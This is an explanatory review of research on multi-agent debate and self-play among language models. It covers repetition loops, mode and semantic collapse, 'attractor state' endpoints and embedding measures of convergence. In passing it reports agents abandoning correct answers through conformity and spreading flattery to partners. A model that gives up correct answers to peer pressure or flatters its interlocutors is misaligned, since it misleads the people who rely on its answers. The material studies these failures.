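# Multi-agent debate and coordination among language models, and whether long exchanges become repetitive and worse

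## How language models debate and coordinate

Multi-agent debate is a method in which several language models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, in the hope of reaching a better answer than one model would give alone. In related methods, models pool answers, argue before a judge or divide a task among themselves. An agent is one running instance of a language model with its own instructions and message history, and several agents may run on the same model. Many studies report that such groups outperform single models, but others have found that agents repeat themselves, converge on one style or persuade one another to abandon correct answers.

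*MARG* (2024) describes a system for reviewing scientific papers in which a leader agent sends messages to a group of worker agents, and the workers send back their comments. Sometimes the conversation continues after the task is complete. The leader writes "Thank you all for your feedback and cooperation." The workers answer "You're welcome, Agent 0." The leader then thanks them for their responses, and they reply again, until the agents are sending exactly the same messages over and over. The designers had to add a check that detects duplicate messages and tells the agent not to send them again.

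### The standard debate

Most work on multi-agent debate follows a procedure from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, write it out formally. It has five steps:

1. Every agent receives the question and answers it, with its reasoning, before seeing any other answer.
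2. The system gives each agent the question again, the agent's own last answer and the last answers of all the others. If these are too long to fit, a further call to a model summarizes them.
3. Every agent writes a new answer.
4. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 for a number of rounds that the designer has fixed beforehand.
5. The answer that most agents give in the last round becomes the answer of the group.

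In a round, every agent answers once, and a turn is a single agent's message. Wynn and colleagues count the agents' independent first answers as round zero and then run two rounds of debate, so each agent answers three times.

In this version, an agent's new answer depends only on the question and the previous round's answers. If every agent drops an answer, it therefore disappears from the debate unless an agent works it out again. The standard debate is also a closed loop, with no input from users, tests or new documents after the first prompt. The procedure involves less conflict than the word "debate" suggests. Wynn and colleagues, using a prompt from Du and colleagues, give each agent the other agents' reasoning as "additional advice" and ask for an updated answer. They do not instruct agents to attack or defend arguments.

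Du and colleagues ran their main experiments with three agents and two rounds of debate. They reported better mathematical and strategic reasoning than with a single model, and fewer false statements in factual answers. The result prompted much of the later research, but the debaters were 2023 models, so the size of the gains does not show how much debate helps current models.

Later systems differ in how they end a debate. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found three common ways to settle on an answer: a majority vote, a judge, or consensus, which Tillmann takes to mean that no agent disagrees with the proposed solution. Papers do not always make clear whether they mean a vote or a consensus. Almost all systems also stop after a fixed number of iterations so that the debate cannot run forever.

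### Judges, synthesizers and teams

Judged debate is older than the standard procedure and has a different purpose. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge unaided. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, then picks the winner. The game is zero-sum. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob are asked where to go on vacation, and Alice answers Alaska while Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. If Alice now switches to Hawaii, she loses because she has given up on Alaska, whereas the point of the standard procedure is for agents to change their answers. Whether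 the judge reaches the truth depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, which is an empirical question.

In a mixture-of-agents, models combine one another's answers without arguing. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) arrange models in layers. The agents in the first layer, called proposers, answer the user's request independently. Each agent in the next layer receives the request and all the answers from the previous layer, and synthesizes them into a new answer. The prompt includes a warning that some of the answers may be biased or incorrect. The default version uses six open models and three layers, and one model, the aggregator, writes the final answer. When the same models fill successive layers, a layer looks much like a round of debate. The main difference is that the prompt does not mark which earlier answer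 was the agent's own, so no agent has a position to hold or abandon.

Agents can work as a team by taking different roles. In *CAMEL*, Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) start with a person's rough idea, such as a trading bot for the stock market, and two roles, such as stock trader and Python programmer. One agent turns the idea into a specific task. The trader then gives one instruction at a time and the programmer answers each with a solution, both working from the conversation so far. Only the trader decides when the task is done, and it ends the conversation with an agreed marker. Li and colleagues added the marker because agents might otherwise keep saying "thank you" or "goodbye" indefinitely. They also capped conversations at 40 messages.

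They compared the team's solutions to 100 tasks with single answers from gpt-3.5-turbo, the model both agents ran on. People preferred the team's solution in 76.3% of votes and the single answer in 10.4%. The comparison was somewhat tilted in the team's favor because GPT-4, a stronger model, had first condensed the team's conversation into a finished solution but had not reworked the single answer.

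Tillmann describes all such systems as graphs, in which an arrow from one agent to another means that the second sees the first one's output. Arrows run both ways between every pair of agents in the standard debate, but only forward from layer to layer in a mixture-of-agents. The graph also gives an idea of how much computation a debate takes. Three agents who all read one another make six readings per round, and ten make ninety.

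### Why a group might beat one model

One reason to use groups of agents is statistical. Suppose three agents answer questions with two possible answers, each agent is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is then right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, and with five such agents the probability rises to 0.837. If the agents all fail on the same questions, however, the vote is right 70% of the time, the same as a single agent. Voting can also reduce accuracy. If each agent is right only 40% of the time and errors are independent, a vote of three is right about 35% of the time.

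A majority vote among several agents can improve accuracy without any discussion. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Wynn and colleagues found that one Llama-3.1-8B agent answered 76.4% correctly, while a majority vote among three copies, taken before any debate, got 87.6%. When a study finds that a debate beats a single agent, the gain may therefore come from the vote rather than the discussion. It is fairer to compare the debate with the same number of agents voting on their first answers.

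Discussion could add criticism. An agent that skipped a step may find it in another agent's reasoning and correct itself. For this to raise accuracy, the agent has to change its answer because the other argument is better. If it conforms, changing its answer because two others disagree, the discussion only carries out the majority vote early and loses some information. Wynn and colleagues saw a good deal of conformity, with agents frequently moving from correct to incorrect answers after reading their peers' responses.

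Both benefits depend on agents that still differ from one another. *Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show that a debate among agents with similar abilities or similar responses can simply converge on the majority opinion. It will probably do so even if that opinion is a misconception the models learned from shared training data. Wang and colleagues found experimental support for variety on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4-based evaluator compares answers with a reference model's. Synthesis from six different models won 61.3% of comparisons, against 56.7% for synthesis from six answers by one model. But the evaluator measured preference, and the mix of models that produces the most preferred answers may not produce the most accurate ones. Wynn and colleagues found that adding a weaker model to a debate often lowered accuracy, even when stronger models outnumbered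 it. It seems that agents should make different mistakes without making many more of them, which is harder to arrange than simply mixing models.

### Mode collapse and model collapse

How much a group of agents differs at the start depends partly on how varied each model's output is. In mode collapse, a model's outputs narrow to a few typical ones even though many others would be acceptable. The term comes from work on generative adversarial networks, an older type of generative model. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) applied it to language models, based on 4,374 stories collected from three OpenAI models. The prompts varied the requested author's education, ethnicity and gender. The newest model, gpt-3.5-turbo, kept naming characters Amara, Rachel and Mary whatever author the prompt requested. Hamilton suspected that the cause was too much alignment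 training, the stage at which developers adjust a model to human preferences, but a sample of three models from one company is too narrow to establish this.

There is a mathematical reason to suspect that stage. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that training only to maximize a reward pushes all probability towards the highest-scoring answers. Developers therefore add a penalty, with a weight β, for moving away from the original model. The best solution then gives each answer a probability proportional to p₀ × exp(r/β), where p₀ is its original probability and r its reward. If two answers were equally likely at first and their rewards differ by 1, the higher-scoring one becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β = 0.1. At β = 0.1 the lower-scoring answer has in practice disappeared, even if people would have liked it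 nearly as well.

The loss of variety persists in newer models. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) still treats it as a side effect of alignment training and proposes a method to counter it. But it isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares the similarity among a model's outputs with the similarity within the target data, and finds that some models are more varied than the target on some datasets.

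Model collapse has a similar name but is a different process, in which a model deteriorates because its developers train it on text that models have generated. The damage is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. During a debate the weights stay fixed and only the message history grows, so an agent that starts repeating itself in round ten has not undergone model collapse. However, *Diverse Preference Optimization* warns that uniform outputs can contribute to model collapse when they are used as training data, and Li and colleagues built CAMEL partly to generate conversations for training.

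Mode collapse can occur without a conversation, so a researcher can observe it by asking one model the same question a hundred times. In a debate, it may appear in the first round, when agents independently give nearly identical answers.

### Repetition, narrowing, agreement and error

Four things can happen as a debate goes on, and discussions of "collapse" often run them together.

The plainest kind of repetition is the verbatim loop, in which the same or nearly the same messages recur. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) includes a conversation in which two characters, Naomi and Donovan, plan a team activity. The developers had left the reward for non-repetition out of the training, and from turn 14 to turn 19 the characters alternate the same two messages of thanks and enthusiasm. In *Convergence of Outputs When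 Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), pairs of models stayed coherent for several steps and then, in most conversations, copied each other's last message until the run ended. A program can find such loops by comparing the messages' text.

In semantic collapse, the meaning of a conversation narrows and the models repeat the same content in different words. Comparing strings does not detect this. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on controversial topics. Some debates opened with arguments but ended in mutual thanks or near-identical paraphrases of one point.

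Agreement measures only how many agents give the same final answer. The standard debate is supposed to produce agreement, so it is not in itself a sign of failure. Agents can also agree on a wrong answer, and Du and colleagues observed groups that did so confidently.

A group of models loses accuracy when its answers are right less often in later rounds than in earlier ones. A decline in the quality of a group's answer over successive rounds is called problem drift. Researchers need to know the right answers to measure a loss of accuracy, so most of the evidence comes from mathematics, multiple-choice questions and similar tasks. An open discussion of tax policy, for example, has no answer key, so a person or another model has to grade its quality.

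Repetition and error do not always occur together in practice. In a short example from Du and colleagues, the agents correct an error, agree on the right answer, and then repeat the same sentence. The reviewing agents in *MARG* often began exchanging courtesies after their work was complete. An agent can also be argued out of a correct answer in varied prose, which a search for repetition would not flag. Scoring messages one at a time can miss problems as well. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that when a model's outputs collapse during training, each output may still be of high quality, and the narrowing becomes visible only when someone compares many of them.

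### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Studies that measure narrowing of meaning usually use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of texts. A separate model computes the embeddings and is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Ko and Geiping turn every message into a list of 384 numbers.

Cosine similarity measures how nearly two such arrows point the same way. For embeddings a and b the formula is

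cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line adds the products of the matching numbers in the two lists, and the bottom multiplies the lengths of the arrows. If each text had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (6, 8) would point in the same direction and score 1, while (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96. (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at a right angle and would score 0, and arrows pointing in opposite directions score −1.

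A researcher can apply the measure to successive messages, to see whether a conversation is still changing, or to messages from different agents in the same round, to see whether the agents have become alike. Two messages about nuclear power will resemble each other because they share a topic, so Ko and Geiping subtract the average embedding for the topic from each message's embedding. They then measure distances between the adjusted embeddings, which reflect the model, the role and the stage of the conversation.

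Messages can also be close in embedding space and still disagree. For example, "the plan will cut emissions" and "the plan will not cut emissions" contradict each other but share a subject and nearly all their words. Ko and Geiping found this with Grok 4.1, which they assigned to support a proposal in some debates and oppose it in others. Its messages in the two roles moved close together in the embedding space, but their stances remained different.

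## Loops and typical endpoints in open-ended conversations

When two models talk without a task, no final answer ends the conversation, so the experimenter usually fixes the number of turns in advance. The conversation is a closed loop, so apart from chance, its course depends only on the models, the opening prompt and the earlier messages. A model's long conversations often end in the same kind of text whatever the topic. That kind of text is the model's endpoint region, which many authors call an attractor state.

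### The "spiritual bliss" conversations

The best-known case appears in the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's May 2025 report on how it tested the model. Staff had two copies of the model talk to each other (self-play), with minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies quickly turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and wrote in spiritual or poetic language. By 30 turns, most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, and many included Sanskrit, strings of emoji or nearly blank messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

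The 90–100% figure applies only to the opening phase. Ko and Geiping cite a rate of over 90% for the whole progression, but Anthropic did not say exactly how many conversations reached the end.

The same words recurred across 200 conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" appeared in every conversation, about 96 times on average, and "eternal" and "dance" each appeared in at least 99% of them. Emoji use varied more. A spiral symbol appeared in only 16.5% of the conversations, but 2,725 times in one of them.

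The ending depended partly on whether the models could stop. When the experimenters let them end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they had typically not reached the spiritual language, emoji and silence. The last phase may therefore be what Opus 4 produces when it has finished talking but has to send another message. The reviewing agents in *MARG* were in a similar position when they repeatedly thanked one another after completing their task.

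Having a task did not always prevent this. In Anthropic's automated audits, where another model tried to draw out harmful behavior, Opus 4 entered the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of cases. One conversation began with plans for a darknet network and ended in short lines of Buddhist vocabulary. But the audits ran for a fixed number of turns, and an auditor that had finished its assignment would start talking more freely with Opus 4. In some of the 13%, Opus 4 may have entered the state only after the task was over and the conversation had become open-ended.

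Anthropic had not deliberately trained the model to do this and did not identify a cause. Ko and Geiping cite a possible explanation from the writer Scott Alexander, in which each copy reflects its partner's positive tendencies back slightly more strongly. If every message were 5% warmer than the last, the warmth would grow by a factor of 1.05³⁰, or about 4.3, over 30 messages. If this explanation is right, models with different leanings should reach different endpoints.

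Anthropic's follow-up tests provide less evidence about self-play. Its *System Card Addendum* (2025), for Claude Opus 4.1, covers 1,160 simulated conversations of 24 to 64 turns with each of three models. A scoring model looked for unprompted spiritual statements and found them rare, with no clear change from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1. However, the partner in these conversations was an auditor pursuing a scenario, usually an extreme one. *Section 5*, an outside summary of Anthropic's welfare assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, reports less spiritual behavior than in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This finding also comes from audits and doesn't settle what two copies would do if left alone.

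### Other models, other endpoints

In February 2026, researchers posted an informal experiment that compared several models in self-play. They gave both copies of each model a system prompt saying only that it was a helpful assistant, then ran each conversation for 30 turns. The five opening prompts were all variations on an invitation to discuss anything, and each model's conversations ended in roughly the same way with all five.

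The endpoints had little in common. Two copies of GPT-5.2 would start from a big question, turn it into a governance framework and then revise the framework endlessly. Grok drifted into word salad. Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck less than the others. Its copies discussed honesty and self-awareness for several turns, agreed that they had reached a natural end, and then exchanged empty messages until one of them wrote that this was also a loop.

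The researchers then tried to keep GPT-5.2 away from its usual endpoint. Asking it to talk about climbing was not enough. The copies began with styles of climbing, moved on to why gyms grade their routes differently, and drafted a script for settling arguments about grades. They then polished one line of the script and sent it back and forth unchanged. The researchers also tried a stricter system prompt, with an instruction to talk as people do and nine prohibitions, including bans on frameworks, numbered versions, code and decision trees. Invited to discuss anything, the copies began with why busy days can feel unsatisfying. By turn 22 one copy was offering a menu of choices that led to a ten-minute exercise, and the last turn was a set of rules for writing a paragraph.

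The two measures worked better together. In three runs with both the prohibitions and the climbing prompt, the copies were still talking about climbing at the end. But by then they were diagnosing falls as chains of causes, with the same precision that GPT-5.2 otherwise used to design procedures.

Another idea was to have one copy play a human user, whose requests might keep the conversation ordinary. Grok's conversation began with a question about spreadsheets and ended in capital letters, mixing fantasy football, video games and recipes. Claude found more creative ways to leave, such as closing an imaginary laptop, while still exchanging hearts.

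Pointing out a loop did not break it either. When Claude Sonnet talked with Grok, the two invented a color and wrote a covenant in its honor. Sonnet then said that they were only reworking their own output, and Grok agreed in the same inflated style. They ended by sending each other the same few symbols.

Most of this evidence comes from researchers reading and judging a few transcripts per condition. It shows that conversations do reach these endpoints, and can do so even when the models are explicitly told not to, but it doesn't reliably show how often either happens.

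### What training contributes

The same researchers considered the theory that models repeat patterns because talking to another assistant pushes them outside what they learned as assistants. The models trained mostly on conversations with users, so when they talk to each other they may fall back on the behavior of a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

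They explored this using OLMo, a family of open models with public checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. The base model goes through three further stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is better. In reinforcement learning, its outputs are scored, and it becomes more likely to produce the ones that score well.

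Supervised fine-tuning produced the most rigid loops. After 1,000 steps, the model repeated bullet points about its role as an assistant, followed by ever longer chains of postscripts. After 6,000 steps, it discussed some actual topics, but each of the five conversations ended up repeating two messages word for word. Preference training then brought back variety, including programming tutorials and a fantasy story whose plot kept developing.

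Reinforcement learning changed the endpoint again. Its early checkpoints produced the richest conversations, on physics, gene editing and deep-sea squid. By step 2,300, four out of five conversations ended in meditative fragments in which the copies told each other that they were present and waiting. The finished models covered a range of topics and had no single endpoint in common. Some of their conversations became long farewells that changed wording at every turn and never concluded.

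This fits poorly with the theory. All the checkpoints descend from the same base model, so if they were reverting to it, their endpoints should resemble one another more than they do. The content of the loops doesn't fit either, because a model learns to offer assistance and talk about being an AI mainly from assistant training, not from ordinary text. Ko and Geiping relay a nearly opposite account, in which a model without a human partner settles into whatever manner its training reinforced most. That account fits GPT-5.2's frameworks and the early OLMo loops, but it is less clear why reinforcement learning would have favored meditation.

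The theory may still be right about repetition itself. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* connects two actual base models, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B, with no prompt or instructions. Each conversation starts from one sentence, and each model receives only the other's latest output. A conversation lasts 25 turns of two messages each, and each message is at most 50 tokens (words or parts of words).

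The 50 opening sentences came from Wikipedia, news articles, scientific papers, novels and another language model. Manual inspection showed that 35 of the 50 conversations became repetitive before the end. One started with train stations at night, moved to coffee shops and finished with a list of local places the writer likes to visit, such as the grocery store and the auto parts store. The other 15 never entered a loop, though some changed subject abruptly or switched to code.

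Base models can therefore loop without any assistant training. The setup encouraged looping here, because each model received only the last message and had no record of having answered the same message before, whereas chat models usually receive the whole conversation. The length limit also cut messages off in mid-sentence, and according to the study, longer outputs might change the pattern. It seems that the tendency to repeat can predate assistant training, while later training largely determines what a model repeats and how soon.

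### Mapping the endpoints

Researchers can study where conversations end up more systematically with embeddings than with funny transcripts, which are easy to pick out but hard to compare. The results depend on what the researchers embed.

Bricknell's *Mapping LLM attractor states* (2026) looks for clusters in the replies of a single model, DeepSeek-V3. Bricknell gave the model the 1,000 longest conversations from a public collection, ending each with a request to describe which part of itself felt "most alive". The embeddings of the replies fell into five clusters. A simple classifier could predict a reply's cluster from the conversation alone with a kappa of 0.505, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

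The clusters largely follow the content of the conversations. About 20% of the conversations were close to pornographic, and one of the five clusters was "sensual / embodied". Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Bricknell also tried, had no such cluster. Clusters that depend on content are almost the reverse of an endpoint region, which is supposed to appear whatever the topic. A commenter also said the wording of the final question might be producing the clusters, and suggested testing this with a very different question. The study involves no conversation between models, so it shows how the preceding text affects a reply but not where a long exchange will settle.

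Ko and Geiping embed the messages themselves. Their 20-turn debates covered 20 topics, from the death penalty to Pokémon Go. They told one agent that it believed in the supporting view and the other that it believed in the opposing one, and gave each a few reasons for its side and a neutral opening message. Some debates paired a model with itself (self-play), and others paired two different models (mixed-play). A turn seems to include a message from each agent, since they compare the two agents' messages within the same turn.

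In self-play, the average paths of the models started close together and separated over the debate. To measure how distinct the endpoints were, Ko and Geiping took each model's last messages on all topics and computed a basin separation score:

S(A) = D(A, B) / W(A)

W(A) measures the spread of model A's endpoints as their average squared distance from their center. D(A, B) is the average squared distance between A's endpoints and those of B, the other model for which this distance is smallest. All eight models scored above 1, from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, which Ko and Geiping take as evidence that every model has its own region.

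But the score cannot fall below 1, and two identical sets score 2. Suppose A's endpoints lie at 0 and 2 on a line, so their center is 1 and their spread is 1. If both of B's endpoints lie at 1, every squared distance is 1 and the score is 1. If B's endpoints also lie at 0 and 2, the squared distances are 0, 4, 4 and 0, so the average and the score are both 2. Four of the eight models score below 2 because Gemini Flash's tightly clustered endpoints lie closer to those models' centers than their own endpoints do on average.

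Other checks give better, though still modest, support. Ko and Geiping repeated some of the self-play debates three times and got comparable endpoints. They also replaced the supporter and opponent with two neutral discussants, and the models' paths still separated. In a two-dimensional projection of the embeddings, they computed silhouette scores, which run from −1 to 1 and are positive when items lie closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. Grouping the endpoints by model gave 0.066, and grouping them by topic gave −0.032. The endpoints therefore cluster more by model than by topic, but the models' regions overlap a good deal.

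Conversations on different topics became more similar by the end for Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5, but less similar for the other five models.

In the study of dynamical systems, an attractor is a set of states that a system approaches from many starting points and returns to after a disturbance. Ko and Geiping use the term by analogy when they describe "attractor-like" regions. They did not test whether conversations return to these regions after being disturbed, and at turn 20 the messages were still moving away from the opening topic. Twenty turns may be too few to show whether a conversation has settled in a region or is only passing through it.

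### How models pull on their partners

Mixed-play adds a question that self-play can't answer, which is whose habits win when two models meet. Ko and Geiping compare where each model ends up with a partner and where it ends up with a copy of itself, topic by topic. Let s be the embedding of a model's last message in self-play and m the embedding of its last message in mixed-play. The partnerward pull on A is

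α(A) = (m_A − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

It gives the share of the way that A has moved from its own usual endpoint towards B's. A pull of 0 means no movement in that direction, and 1 means that A has gone the full distance. Pair contraction measures how much closer the two models have come to each other:

C = 1 − |m_A − m_B| / |s_A − s_B|

Suppose A alone ends at (0, 0) and B alone ends at (10, 0). When they debate, A ends at (2, 4) and B at (5, 0). A moved 2 of the 10 units towards B, a pull of 0.2, and B moved 5 units towards A, a pull of 0.5. A therefore dominates by the difference, 0.3. The distance between them fell from 10 to 5, a contraction of 50%. It would have been 70% if A had not also moved 4 units sideways.

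The mean contraction over 17 pairings was 23.6%, so models that debate each other become somewhat more alike but stay distinct. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano came closest together, with a contraction of 68.0%, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended slightly farther apart than they would have alone. If Ko and Geiping average the endpoints over all topics before measuring the distances, mean contraction rises to 44.0% and the dominant model changes in 7 of the 17 pairings. They prefer the topic-by-topic figures above, which do not let differences between topics cancel out.

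The table lists the pull alongside two of the self-play measures. The change in spread is the spread of a model's messages across topics at the last turn divided by the spread at the first turn.

| Model | Separation score | Change in spread | Average pull towards partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.31 | 1.49 | 0.266 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 0.87 | 0.357 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 0.63 | 0.442 |
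| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 1.48 | 0.517 |
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 0.60 | 0.540 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 1.51 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 1.31 | 0.665 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.84 | 2.59 | self-play only, 10 turns |

Claude Haiku moved least and pulled all its partners towards itself more than they pulled it, although its lead over Qwen was too small to be certain. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, and Ko and Geiping describe it as malleable. But it debated only GPT-4o mini, so its 0.665 may reflect that pairing as much as the model. The other six models all debated one another, so comparisons among them are safer.

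Gemini Flash moved more than halfway towards its partners, even though its endpoints in self-play were the most tightly clustered and the most distinct from those of other models.

A positive pull can also arise without any influence. If one self-play debate happened to end in an unusual place, a repeat would probably end somewhere more typical, which is on average nearer to the partner's endpoint, so the formula would register a pull. Ko and Geiping used self-play to set a baseline for sideways movement. Sideways movement averaged 0.817 of the distance between the two models' usual endpoints, compared with 0.752 expected from ordinary differences between topics. The pull needs a similar baseline before its absolute size can be interpreted as influence. The difference between Claude Haiku and the other models is harder to attribute to chance.

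Changes in style support the idea that some of the pull is real. Ko and Geiping had another model, GPT-OSS-20B, score every message for traits such as flattery, rebuttal and meta-commentary (comments on the conversation itself). In self-play, Claude Haiku scored highest for meta-commentary at 0.331, followed by Qwen 3.5 at 0.116. When other models debated Haiku, their meta-commentary scores were on average 0.151 higher than in self-play. Flattery spread in the same way from Gemini Flash Lite, Qwen 3.5 and GPT-4o mini.

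In a debate about banning cell phones in schools, Haiku asked whether the two agents had tested their consensus or were only reinforcing it. Gemini Flash Lite praised this as "a critical metacognitive insight" and began to analyze the conversation too. Haiku later described their pattern: Gemini stated a position, Haiku complicated it, Gemini incorporated the complication, and the discussion became more abstract. Gemini accepted this description, and Haiku's accurate comment on the loop became part of the loop, as had also happened with Sonnet and Grok.

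Across all the debates, the tone became less argumentative and friendlier. Between the first three turns and the last three, agreement with the previous message rose from 0.279 to 0.688 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the share of rebuttal fell from 0.157 to 0.061. A score for reliance on logic and evidence over feeling, also from −1 to 1, fell from 0.411 to −0.188. In one debate, copies of Claude Opus 4.5 drifted into symbolic reflection much like that in Opus 4's conversations, even though they had opposing roles.

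None of the traits measures the quality of an argument, and an endpoint region is not in itself a sign of poor quality, so this is not necessarily a decline, although it looks like one for a debate meant to test a policy. Grok's messages remained the most adversarial and among the most reliant on evidence. Ko and Geiping also asked the agents to rate their own positions after every turn. Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to soften towards neutrality in both roles, but Grok did not.

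The agents' wording also became repetitive faster than their ideas did, at least within 20 turns. Their vocabulary shrank, and consecutive messages shared longer sequences of words. On a scale where 1 means identical wording, this overlap levelled off between about 0.67 and 0.85 for the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models but only rose from about 0.13 to 0.2 for Grok and Claude. The similarity of the embeddings did not rise with it, and in several cases it stayed flat or fell. Other researchers have run conversations for 200 to 1,000 rounds, long enough to see whether the meaning narrows too.

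## Narrowing of meaning over hundreds of rounds

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied these longer conversations in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* and found semantic collapse even while the agents' vocabulary kept growing.

Each conversation had three agents running on the same model, with no topic, task or roles. The prompt gave each agent a name, listed the other two and invited it to take any action in "an infinite space with no constraints or rules". In each round the agents spoke in random order. A referee model classified every message, and if a message addressed other agents, the system passed it to them so that they could react. This brought each round to about seven messages. Apart from the prompt, each agent saw only the latest rounds and some older messages that the system retrieved from a database by relevance.

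Kong and colleagues ran three of these conversations with each of five models. The models included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, so the results don't come only from older ones.

### Distance from the start

To follow a run, Kong and colleagues divide it into stretches of ten rounds and compute one embedding for each stretch. If e₁ is the embedding of the first stretch and eₜ that of stretch t, their main measures are:

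- within-run diversity, 1 − cos(eₜ, e₁), the distance between the current stretch and the start of the same run
- step-to-step movement, 1 − cos(eₜ, eₜ₋₁), the distance between the current stretch and the one before it
- cross-run diversity, the average distance between separate runs of the same model at the same stretch

A constant distance from the start doesn't prove that a conversation has narrowed. Suppose it begins at (1, 0, 0), moves to (0, 1, 0) and then to (0, 0, 1). Its distance from the start is 1 after each move, so within-run diversity has levelled off, even though the conversation has changed subject completely. Levelling off suggests narrowing only if either the distance from the start or the size of the steps is small.

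In the 15 runs, within-run diversity rose quickly and then levelled off. The last 500 rounds were a mean distance of 0.192 from the first ten, and in the second half of the runs that distance grew by only about 0.001 per 100 rounds. Kong and colleagues also fitted a curve to just the first 50 rounds of a run. It predicted the final level with an average error of 0.060, which suggests that much of the movement happens early.

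They also checked that the distances reflect meaning. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 rated the similarity of 200 pairs of stretches without seeing the distances, and their ratings had rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.72 with the distances. But the size of a distance depends on how much text goes into each embedding. Ten rounds contain thousands of words, and averaging over them hides much of the variation between messages. When Kong and colleagues compared single messages with the first message of a run, using a slightly different set of models, the mean distance reached 0.458 by message 92.

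Better evidence of narrowing comes from a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together and doesn't use embeddings. The effective number of topics in a ten-round stretch fell from 2.38 in the first 100 rounds to 1.65 in the last 100, and the average share of the largest topic rose from 71% to 84%. The researchers had to choose how many topics the model would use, but the decline appeared with every number they tried, from 10 to 50. The Vendi score, which measures the variety among samples of text, showed less narrowing, falling only from 0.716 to 0.696.

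The contrast with vocabulary is less striking than it first appears, because Kong and colleagues count all the different words the agents have used since the start, a total that can never fall. Its growth also slowed sharply, from 4.7 new words per 100 words in the first 200 rounds to 0.7 in the last 200. The later rate was still about twice that expected from drawing words at random with the run's own word frequencies.

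### Comparison with people

People range more widely than agents when discussing the same question. Kong and colleagues took six questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit and gave each to three-agent groups running on four different models. They compared 20,000 tokens of each group's discussion with 20,000 tokens of the human replies, in windows of 200 tokens. The average distance from the first window was 0.507 for the human discussions and 0.367 for the agents'. These windows are far shorter than ten rounds, so neither figure is comparable with the 0.192.

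Some of the variety in a Reddit thread may come from its many contributors. Adjusting for this reduced the gap only from 0.140 to 0.126.

Most of the difference between people and models is present from the start, and only a small part of it could be due to the length of the conversation. In a larger comparison, with 2,000 Reddit threads on many subjects, the second message's distance from the first was already 0.690 for people and 0.283 for models. At message 92, the distance from the first message was 0.748 for people and 0.458 for models, so the gap had shrunk. In the six matched discussions, the variety within each part of the discussion rose slightly over time for people and fell slightly for models.

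### Thirteen attempts to restore variety

Kong and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of change to the system, mostly with three runs of 200 rounds per model and condition. The table lists a rise or fall only where it stayed statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

| Change | Tested on | Within-run diversity | Cross-run diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature from 0 to 2 | four models | fell for Phi-4 at 2 | fell for two models at 1.2 and 2 |
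| Longer messages | four models | no reliable change | fell for three |
| Penalty for resembling recent messages | Llama 3 8B | no reliable change | fell |
| No long-term memory | GPT-4-mini | no reliable change | fell |
| More varied retrieval from memory | four models | no reliable change | fell for two |
| Different prompts and personas | four models | fell for two with some prompts | fell for all four with some prompts |
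| Three different models together | one mixed group | no reliable change | fell |
| "Uncensored" models | two models | no reliable change | fell for one |
| Less sycophancy | Llama 3 8B | no reliable change | no reliable change |
| Training for diversity | Qwen 7B | early jump, no reliable gain afterwards | rose |
| One, five or ten agents | up to four models | no reliable change | fell for some models |
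| Other agent frameworks | up to four models each | no reliable change | fell for some models |
| Bursts of unrelated text | GPT-4-mini | no reliable change | no reliable change |

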